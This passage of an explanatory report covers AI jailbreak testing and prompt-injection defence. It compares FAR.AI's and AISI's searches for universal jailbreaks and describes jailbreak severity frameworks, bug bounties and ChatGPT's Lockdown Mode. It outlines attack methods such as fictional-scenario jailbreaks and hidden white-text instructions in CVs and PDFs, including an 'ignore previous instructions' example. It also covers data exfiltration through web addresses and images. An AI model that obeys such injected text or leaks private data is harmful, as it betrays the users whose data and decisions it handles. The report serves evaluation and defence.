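Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the specific technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. It did not publish the number of attempts or explain how much the wording varied between them. Like Microsoft's test of Phi-3, this result is for a known attack and provides little evidence of how well the defense would work against a new one.

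Someone who keeps trying can succeed even if less than 1% of attempts work, and Anthropic relies on other safeguards to catch such people. It analyses patterns of use after the fact, and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledges that this policy has hurt its relations with customers. When Fable 5 returned, the company also invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws.

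The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic gave no test results to support this. Since the researchers also thought highly of the old safeguards, their opinion is not evidence that the new classifier made Fable 5 safer.

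### The cost to users

Users had complained about needless blocks even before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. At the launch, Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic head of product management, acknowledged that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first. Fortune also reported Anthropic's early finding that at least 95% of sessions ran on Fable 5 without falling back to Opus 4.8.

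That leaves up to 5% of sessions with at least one blocked request. The share of individual requests blocked is smaller because a session can contain many. If each session had ten requests, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being blocked, about 5% of sessions would be affected. The rate also varies widely between users. Someone editing a novel may never trigger the cybersecurity classifier, while a security engineer could trigger it several times a day.

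The new classifier made this worse for programmers. Anthropic says it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, presumably because looking for a security flaw resembles looking for any other bug. Techzine expected users to be frustrated because the wider margin now covers some requests that are fairly clearly harmless.

Anthropic promised to reduce the false positives over time, but when it restored access, it gave no false-positive rate for either the old classifier or the new one. Users therefore have no official baseline for measuring improvement. A company that depends on Fable 5 could create its own by sending the same few hundred harmless coding tasks each month and counting the notices that users see when the classifier blocks a request.

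### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 is unusually hard to jailbreak needs outside evidence. Some came in July from FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit, where Timm and colleagues tested models from four developers. They tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after it had returned with the new classifier.

The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some present the harmful request in a particular form, such as a gap to fill in a fictional technical manual. Others add a persona, encode the text or ask a follow-up question. The techniques can be combined in over 100 million ways. The team picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

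The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each area had 72 requests. Half asked for specific technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half were less technical but plainly malicious. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the team tested in three stages, separately for each model and area:

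1. It tried each attack on 8 requests and kept those that worked on at least half.
2. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. It ran the survivors on all 72 requests, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one of the five areas.

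| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

About one random attack in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, and one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok in cybersecurity alone cost $24. Its cost figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

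The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower limit. None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, so the share of attacks that are universal jailbreaks could be anywhere from zero to one in 333.

Three automated judges rated each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and the scoring cautiously counted an attack as successful only if the answer passed all three. Compared with human ratings of 600 answers, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In cybersecurity, they missed 11.4% of real successes. If those misses were evenly spread, an attack would have to work on roughly 85% of cyber requests to reach the measured 75%. Some universal jailbreaks may therefore have gone uncounted, though this would not explain the gap between 0 and several hundred.

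The comparison is good evidence that Fable 5 resists common, publicly known attacks much better than some of its competitors. It can't show whether the new classifier helped, because FAR.AI did not test Fable 5 with the old one. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the test may be too easy to distinguish between the better-defended models.

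Timm and colleagues think the strongest results come from more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic first deployed an advanced safety classifier with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent that July. The test measured each system as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the classifiers from the effect of training the model to refuse.

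### What the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI, a research body within the British government, reached a very different result for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. OpenAI published AISI's findings in the model's system card. AISI tested the safeguards over several rounds and reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI, which strengthened the system in response. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some allowed the model to work as an agent on long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbroken model also seemed to perform as well as usual on public tests of offensive cyber skills.

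OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak with a 50% chance of working, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 0.1%. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, since the same method keeps working.

By the launch on July 9, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. AISI expects further red teaming to find similar ones.

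OpenAI's own tests give a clearer measure of what blocking adds. The company spent over 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end processors searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original blocking on | 10.0% |
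| Jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

The original blocking system stopped most of this attack, and the further mitigations stopped the rest. But the final figure covers only one jailbreak, and OpenAI had designed the mitigations with that attack in mind.

### Why the two results differ

FAR.AI and AISI both looked for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, but they ran very different tests.

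| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Chosen in advance and never adapted to the model's responses | Developed against the system over several rounds |
| Access | The same interface that paying customers use | Also the classifiers' decisions, the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording |
| Tasks | Written answers to a prompt, sometimes with a scripted follow-up | Included long tasks carried out by an agent |
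| Timing | The week of July 13, after release | Several rounds, with fixes in place by the release on July 9 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | Some in every round, all in cybersecurity |

Feedback probably matters most. Suppose a jailbreak needs the right choice in five places, with ten options for each. An attacker who learns only whether the whole combination worked may need 100,000 tries, while one who can see when each choice is right needs at most 50. AISI's testers could see how the classifiers labelled each attempt, which would have given them some of this information. FAR.AI used fixed attacks, so it did not adapt them even to the responses that any customer can see.

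The definitions differ too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a way to carry out harmful processes that need many interactions with a model. FAR.AI's definition depends on the share of separate requests that an attack unlocks. An attack that works well on long hacking tasks but poorly on other cyber requests might meet Davies's definition but not FAR.AI's.

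OpenAI's repairs could explain part of the gap, since FAR.AI tested Sol after OpenAI made them. But FAR.AI and AISI also got different results for the older GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model either, while AISI found one that bypassed its cyber safeguards, as The Decoder reported. This suggests that their different testing methods explain most of the gap.

FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which need a separate search against each live model and would have been too expensive at this scale. Its head, Adam Gleave, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the comparison was not meant to be the hardest possible test. FAR.AI describes a good result as a floor, meaning a model that fails is certainly weak, but one that passes may still not be secure.

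AISI's result probably overstates how quickly an outsider could break GPT-5.6 Sol, because an outsider would see less of the safeguards than AISI did. But adaptive attacks can work without that information. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues list it among the methods they excluded. An outsider's search may produce many blocked requests, which gives the host a chance to notice and ban the account.

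Passing FAR.AI's test is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 can withstand skilled attackers, since GPT-5.6 Sol passed it too. The thousands of hours of red teaming before the launch, which included work by AISI, are more relevant. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30. But it has not said how much access each tester had or how long each one spent, so the result can't be compared directly with AISI's result for Sol. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually.

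## Rating how serious a jailbreak is: the Frontier Model Forum's framework

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was, and they had no common scale for rating it. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can suspend access, patch the system or wait, and each choice does harm if the developer has misjudged how serious the jailbreak is. Suspending Fable 5 took it away from every customer for 19 days, and the patch then blocked more harmless programming requests. Waiting doesn't affect users at first, but it lets attackers keep using the technique. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

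Developers can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency, because researchers keep finding new ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to deal with first when a security problem will never be fully solved. CVSS does this for flaws in code, but it mainly rates the damage to the system that has the flaw. A jailbroken model usually keeps running normally, and the damage falls on whoever the attacker uses it against.

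When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it promised to respond to jailbreaks according to their severity. For the worst kind, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid or banking system, it would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also announced a team to watch around the clock the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's draft scale

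In early July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Its partners in the work included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Ratings run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
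- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The framework rates capability gain, which concerns skill at hacking, separately from ease of weaponization, which concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that speeds up expert hackers but needs hours of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain because the attacker still needs expertise to sort through it. For example, a model might write 50 supposed exploits of which only two work, and only an expert could pick out those two.

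The four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but never lower. They might raise it, for example, because the model has revealed a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, or because no quick fix exists. Two jailbreaks that give attackers the same abilities could therefore get different ratings if the developer can block one within a day but needs months to block the other.

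*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### The Forum's version 1.0

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In November 2026 it released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which it wants developers across the industry to use. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. The Forum renamed three of the four dimensions and scores each dimension from 0 to 3, whereas Anthropic's draft scored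 capability gain up to 4.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model performs about as well in cyberattacks as it would with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it to others | It works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
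| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The first two dimensions make up the jailbreak's severity, and the last two make up its likelihood. The framework adds severity and likelihood to give a final rating from low to critical.

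If the scores were only added together, a well-known trick that any novice could use for many kinds of attack would score 9 of the 12 possible points even if it gave attackers nothing new. The Forum therefore uses capability gain to set both a ceiling and a floor on the rating. The ceiling keeps a jailbreak with no gain from getting a serious rating, however easy or versatile it is. The floor should stop a jailbreak with a large gain from getting a trivial rating just because it is hard to find.

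The reason for the ceiling is clearer if the harm from a jailbreak is treated as a product:

added harm = number of attackers who use it × extra damage each can do because of it

Ease of deployment and ease of discovery mostly affect the number of attackers. If each attacker could do the same damage with another tool, the jailbreak adds no damage, however many attackers there are.

Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps someone flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Attackers can already buy this service on the black market, so the capability gain is zero unless the model produces a better attack than the ones on sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with zero capability gain can still do harm, and that the developer should handle it under its ordinary policies and the usual cybersecurity ratings.

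### Scoring the Amazon finding

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found for Amazon's researchers. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. On this evidence, the jailbreak's capability gain is 0.

The other scores require more guesswork. The technique worked on several vulnerabilities, but finding and exploiting vulnerabilities are closely related tasks, so a score of 1 for scope seems fair. Officials learned of the technique within three days of the release, and CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) mentions reports that several other companies had also jailbroken the model. That suggests a score of about 2 for ease of discovery. A middle score of 2 for ease of deployment is an assumption, because the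 published accounts don't describe how much skill the prompting took.

If no weaker model could find these vulnerabilities or write the exploit, the capability gain might instead be 2. A score of 3 would require the model to perform about as well as it does without safeguards, and finding vulnerabilities is only part of a cyberattack.

| Dimension | Amazon's finding | The same finding if no weaker model could match it |
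|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Effect on the rating | The ceiling keeps it at the bottom | All four scores count |

The total rises by only two points, but the ceiling no longer applies. The developer could fix the problem on its normal schedule in the real case, but would have good reason to hurry in the imaginary one.

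Anthropic's draft gives the same result in the real case, since scoring stops at CJS-0 when the capability gain is zero. In the imaginary case, the two schemes might score discoverability differently. Anthropic gives a 0 if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, as Amazon might have done. The Forum's 0 depends on how much money, access or equipment an attacker would need to find the technique independently.

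The same fact also changes how Anthropic classifies the request itself. Its classifiers sort cybersecurity work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known defenders |
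| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying how malware works | Allow, apart from false positives |

If weaker models can find a vulnerability, helping someone find it is low-risk work in this scheme. If they can't, it is high-risk.

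### Was the finding minor?

Anthropic said Amazon's technique involved only routine defensive work and exposed none of the abilities that set the underlying model apart. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also thought the finding added little to what other models offered. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, disagreed, arguing that nobody can call a jailbreak minor if it enables cyberweapons.

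The government acted on something closer to Sacks's view. According to CNAS, the reports that reached officials suggested that researchers had extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department issued its directive after Anthropic did not fix the jailbreak immediately or disable access to the model. Information can be useful to an attacker even if it is available elsewhere, so both sides could have been right about the facts.

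The Forum's framework measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, so it rests on the same principle as Anthropic's position. An official who thinks a company should never help with a cyberattack, whatever its competitors allow, has no reason to accept a rating based on that comparison. The framework can still narrow the disagreement, because anyone with access to the weaker models can test whether they match the jailbroken one.

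That test has to be fair to both models. If Fable 5 had to search a whole program for a flaw and the testers showed a weaker model only the faulty section, the comparison would make the weaker model look more capable than it is. Testers also need to try the technique on harder targets. If a weaker model can find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, those results added little, but the same prompts might reveal more serious flaws in other software.

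Anthropic's categories also leave some room for disagreement. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The code that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers arguably counts as exploit development, so "routine defensive work" is a generous description of it. Anthropic's stronger argument is that every model it tested could write the same code.

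### A baseline that moves

A jailbreak's score for capability gain can change over time even if the jailbreak itself doesn't. Anthropic illustrates this with the Log4j flaw known as Log4Shell. If someone had used a jailbroken model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, the gain would have been large. A jailbroken model that finds it today adds nothing, because every scanner detects it.

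This makes sense for setting priorities, but a rating needs a date and a list of the models used for comparison. Developers also have to rescore old findings when the facts change. A rating normally falls as competing models improve, but it can rise if someone publishes a previously secret technique.

The moving baseline could also weaken safeguards across the industry. If one developer releases a model that helps with a certain attack, the next can score a similar jailbreak zero and leave it unfixed. The change in baseline is permanent if the first model is open-weight. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they make help with the attack available from more and more models.

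Version 1.0 of the framework covers only cyber misuse, so a jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon would get no score. Extending it to biology would be hard because testers can't safely check a recipe for a pathogen by making one, the way they can check an exploit by running it on a spare computer.

The framework also rates the technique, not the product it targets. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. The same jailbreak could be harmless in a chatbot with no connected tools but disastrous in an agent that can read customer records, so a company that uses AI agents needs its own assessment as well as the Forum's rating.

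The Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21. Until then, it advises against relying on the ratings. A useful trial would give the same findings to several independent teams and compare their scores, particularly because a developer rating jailbreaks of its own models has an incentive to give low scores.

### One jailbreak and many vendors

Ordinary software security already has a procedure for flaws that affect many companies. A researcher reports the flaw to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The coordinator privately contacts the vendors and gives them time to respond before publishing an advisory.

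In April 2025 CERT/CC published an advisory on two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. One, called Inception, asked the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then moved to another in which its safeguards did not apply. The other began by asking the model how it should not answer a certain request. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but warned that the risk was greater because they affected so many systems. Several vendors changed their services in response.

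The advisory gave every vendor the same facts, but there was no common patch, so each AI developer had to adjust its own model or filters. By contrast, when a flaw is in a shared software library, the maintainers can fix it once and everyone else can install the new version. The AI developers' customers also had no version number they could check to confirm that they had the fix.

*Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival scheme from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme that Mozilla started. The scheme gives a technique a higher score the more models and vendors it works on, whereas the Forum's four dimensions don't include the number of vendors affected. It also considers how easily an attacker can adapt the technique to new purposes, much like the Forum's capability scope.

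The Forum's score could even fall when a jailbreak works on more vendors' models. Suppose one prompt unlocks the same dangerous ability in five leading models. If each developer counts the other four jailbroken models as existing alternatives, all five can report a capability gain of zero. The Forum could prevent this by requiring developers to compare a jailbroken model only with tools that would still be available if every vendor blocked the technique.

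The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to privately share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats and dangerous capabilities. A shared severity rating would help a company that receives a warning decide how quickly to test its own models. Companies outside the Forum would still depend on public advisories or direct reports from researchers.

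### What bug bounties accept

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws, but many AI companies' bounties exclude ordinary jailbreaks. Google's AI bounty, which opened in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to write something offensive. It accepted attacks that make a product take a harmful action, such as a hidden instruction that gets an assistant to unlock someone's front door.

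OpenAI has paid for jailbreaks in a narrower area. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's test questions on dangerous biology and chemistry. Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 accepts reports of potential cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't count a prompt that reveals Claude's system prompt as a security problem, because it publishes those system prompts.

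AI Frontiers considers OpenAI and Anthropic the only developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. It also criticises broad non-disclosure agreements and letting companies grade the severity of findings in their own products. A public rating scale would give researchers grounds to challenge a company's grade, but only if they were free to describe what they found.

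## Switching off risky features: ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI doesn't expect training to eliminate prompt injections, the hidden instructions that Google's bug bounty covers. In February 2026 it introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that switches off features an attacker could use to receive stolen data, though the model itself remains vulnerable to prompt injection.

### Why prompt injection has no patch

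Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection". He explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection because both attacks exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way.

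Developers fix SQL injection with a parameterised query. They write the database command in advance with a gap for the visitor's text, which the program sends separately, so the database can always tell the text from the command.

A language model has no equivalent of the gap. The software around the model joins the system prompt, the user's request and any documents into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then estimates

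P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

which is the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. Nothing in this calculation separates tokens that the operator wrote from tokens that a stranger wrote. A developer can put markers around a document to show that it is only data, but the markers are tokens too, and the model may or may not give them enough weight.

David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives this text in the same input as the recruiter's request and may follow it.

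Developers can filter out suspicious text, train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions, or mark the untrusted parts of the input. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but they don't guarantee that the model won't follow an attacker's instructions. David C particularly distrusts filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

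He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable. Designers should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and use ordinary code to limit the damage. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice.

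Anthropic has published more hopeful results for its coding agent, Claude Code. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic had commissioned, tested the agent on 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's approval with automatic checks. The upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 0.4%, or about 4% if each scenario counts only once.

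In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison says he would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code, but he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could protect against a project containing instructions for the agent to run a malicious software package. He considers even a defence that stops 99% of attacks a security failure.

### Three conditions for data theft

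Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three conditions that lets an attacker steal data through prompt injection:

1. The AI system can read private data, such as the user's emails.
2. It also reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could have supplied.
3. It has a way to send information out.

An email assistant can meet all three conditions by itself. The inbox contains private data, anyone can send it a message, and the assistant can write replies.

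Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft, but an assistant that can't read its user's files, or anything written by other people, isn't much use. Willison therefore considers the third condition, a way to send data out, the easiest to remove. He says vendors have usually removed it when researchers reported an attack.

A model can leak data without sending anything that looks like a message. If it opens a web address that ends with a client's name, the site's owner can read the name in the server's records, even if no such page exists. Loading an image can leak data in the same way, because the user's software has to request the image from a server.

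In September 2025, researchers used an image to extract sales contacts' email addresses from Agentforce, a Salesforce AI product. Salesforce had restricted images to a list of approved sites, but one site's registration had expired, so the researchers registered it themselves. Salesforce corrected the list and added another check on the links its agent could produce.

A company could instead ask the user to approve each risky action. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid developers by replacing one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published the result to support auto mode, which it says would have blocked 89% of those commands, so it had an interest in the comparison. Still, the result suggests that people who approve requests all day stop reading them carefully.

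### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 13, 2026) announced the mode for organisations on ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI intended it for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. In June, OpenAI began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

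OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists the restrictions:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages | Search, with results that may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web and may not show any in ordinary answers | Upload and generate images |
| Deep Research, which carries out long online investigations | Off | Search stored pages |
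| Agent Mode, which performs tasks on websites | Off | Do the task by hand |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and coding | Users can't give the generated code network access | Use code that needs no network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files for analysis | Upload files for analysis |

OpenAI describes the restrictions as deterministic, meaning they work the same way every time. In *OpenAI Help* (2026), Willison welcomes the fact that they don't rely on another AI system, which an attacker might also fool. A prompt injection can get the model to try to open a live web page, but the model can't lift the restriction.

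Lockdown Mode restricts web browsing to stop attackers from extracting data through web addresses. Normally, opening a page sends a request to the site's server. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT uses pages that OpenAI has already stored, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. If an injected instruction tells ChatGPT to open a made-up address containing a client's name, that page is very unlikely to be stored, and the attacker's server receives nothing. But someone checking a share price or a train timetable may get an old answer or none.

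Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, the ability to share conversations, or whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models. It also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reports that turning on Lockdown Mode turns off ChatGPT's Developer Mode, and vice versa.

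People with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. This is useful for a search that needs current results, but it brings back the risk in that chat. Starting a new chat for the search is safer than unlocking one that already contains confidential information and a document from a stranger.

OpenAI also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for a few features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the screen where a developer can give the agent internet access. The screen explains what will change, what the risks are and when access is appropriate. The label doesn't block anything. OpenAI plans to remove each label once it decides better safeguards have made the feature safe enough for general use, but its announcement includes no measurable standard for that decision.

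Willison points out that Lockdown Mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, says the mode isn't meant for everyone but is worth the lost features for people at higher risk. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* calls it a "band-aid" because it doesn't fix prompt injection. That is accurate, and OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise, but the mode may prevent more theft than another round of training would.

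### What administrators may still allow

ChatGPT can connect to outside services such as email and file storage through apps, which OpenAI used to call connectors. When Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts in June, apps could use data that OpenAI had already copied from a service, but they could not fetch live data or take "write" actions, such as sending a message or editing a file. OpenAI's current help page is less absolute and says the mode blocks live access and write actions when they conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's personal finance feature and shopping agents don't work in the mode.

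In workplaces that manage their employees' accounts, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app, because some employees need certain apps for essential work. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable any app they don't trust. It also advises against write actions, even in trusted apps, if an attacker could see the result.

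Suppose an employee's ChatGPT can add comments to a project board that outside contractors also read. A dishonest contractor could hide an instruction in a shared document for the model to copy a client's details into a comment. The contractor could then read the details on the board, without ChatGPT opening a web page. OpenAI considers read actions in trusted apps less risky for leaking data because they don't change anything that an outsider could see, though they can still give the model more private data to leak.

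An employee in Lockdown Mode could therefore have weaker protection than someone with a free personal account, depending on what the administrator has enabled. Some organisations can check OpenAI's compliance records to see how employees use apps. David C recommends this kind of monitoring because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an injection, and failed attempts to use a tool may expose them.

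### A hidden instruction with the mode off and on

Suppose a lawyer with a personal account tells ChatGPT the lowest settlement a client would accept. The lawyer then uploads a PDF from the other side and asks for a summary. White text on a white background in the PDF instructs the model to find the client's lowest figure and open a web address that includes it.

| Step | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
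| The lawyer uploads the PDF | The model receives the visible and hidden text | The same |
| The model processes the hidden instruction | It may follow the instruction | It may follow the instruction |
| The model looks for the figure | It can use the chat and any connected apps | It can use the chat and any data that connected apps may still provide |
| The model tries to open the address | Unless another safeguard stops the request, the attacker's server receives the figure | ChatGPT checks only stored pages, so the attacker's server receives nothing |
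| The lawyer reads the summary | The summary may look normal | The summary may look normal |

The theft might fail even with Lockdown Mode off. The model may not act on the hidden text, and ChatGPT has other safeguards against putting private information in web addresses. Lockdown Mode is useful because it doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

A researcher has demonstrated a very similar attack on a real product. In September 2025, just after Notion released version 3.0 of its workspace software, Abi Raghuram reported that hidden white text in a PDF could make Notion's AI agent collect a list of clients and send it out through the web search tool. Anyone who asked the agent to summarise the PDF could have exposed their team's data.

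Insurance Journal (2025) reports that researchers at the security company Radware found a related flaw in ChatGPT that year, which could be used to take data from Gmail accounts connected to Deep Research. OpenAI told Radware that it fixed the flaw on September 3, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Lockdown Mode now removes this route by switching off Deep Research.

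### Confidential data and wrong answers

Lockdown Mode would not stop the job applicant in David C's example, because the applicant is trying to get an interview, not steal data, and the hidden line in the CV can raise the score without sending anything to an outside server. In the lawyer's case, the PDF could contain an instruction to leave a penalty clause out of the summary, and Lockdown Mode would not block that either.

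OpenAI acknowledges that hidden instructions in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make an answer wrong. Lockdown Mode therefore protects data confidentiality much better than the accuracy of ChatGPT's output. A check of model integrity would miss such an attack, as it would a jailbreak.

The lawyer can guard against a misleading summary by reading the important clauses in the original PDF. An organisation that processes thousands of documents can't check each one this way, but it can limit the consequences of a wrong answer. David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A job applicant can't book an interview in the recruiter's calendar, so a model that has read the applicant's CV shouldn't be able to either. It could still write an assessment for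 the recruiter, who would have to remember that the assessment might be wrong.

### The flaws Check Point found in 2026

To close every route by which data can leave ChatGPT, OpenAI has to know about all of them. In 2026, researchers at Check Point, a security company, reported several that it had left open.

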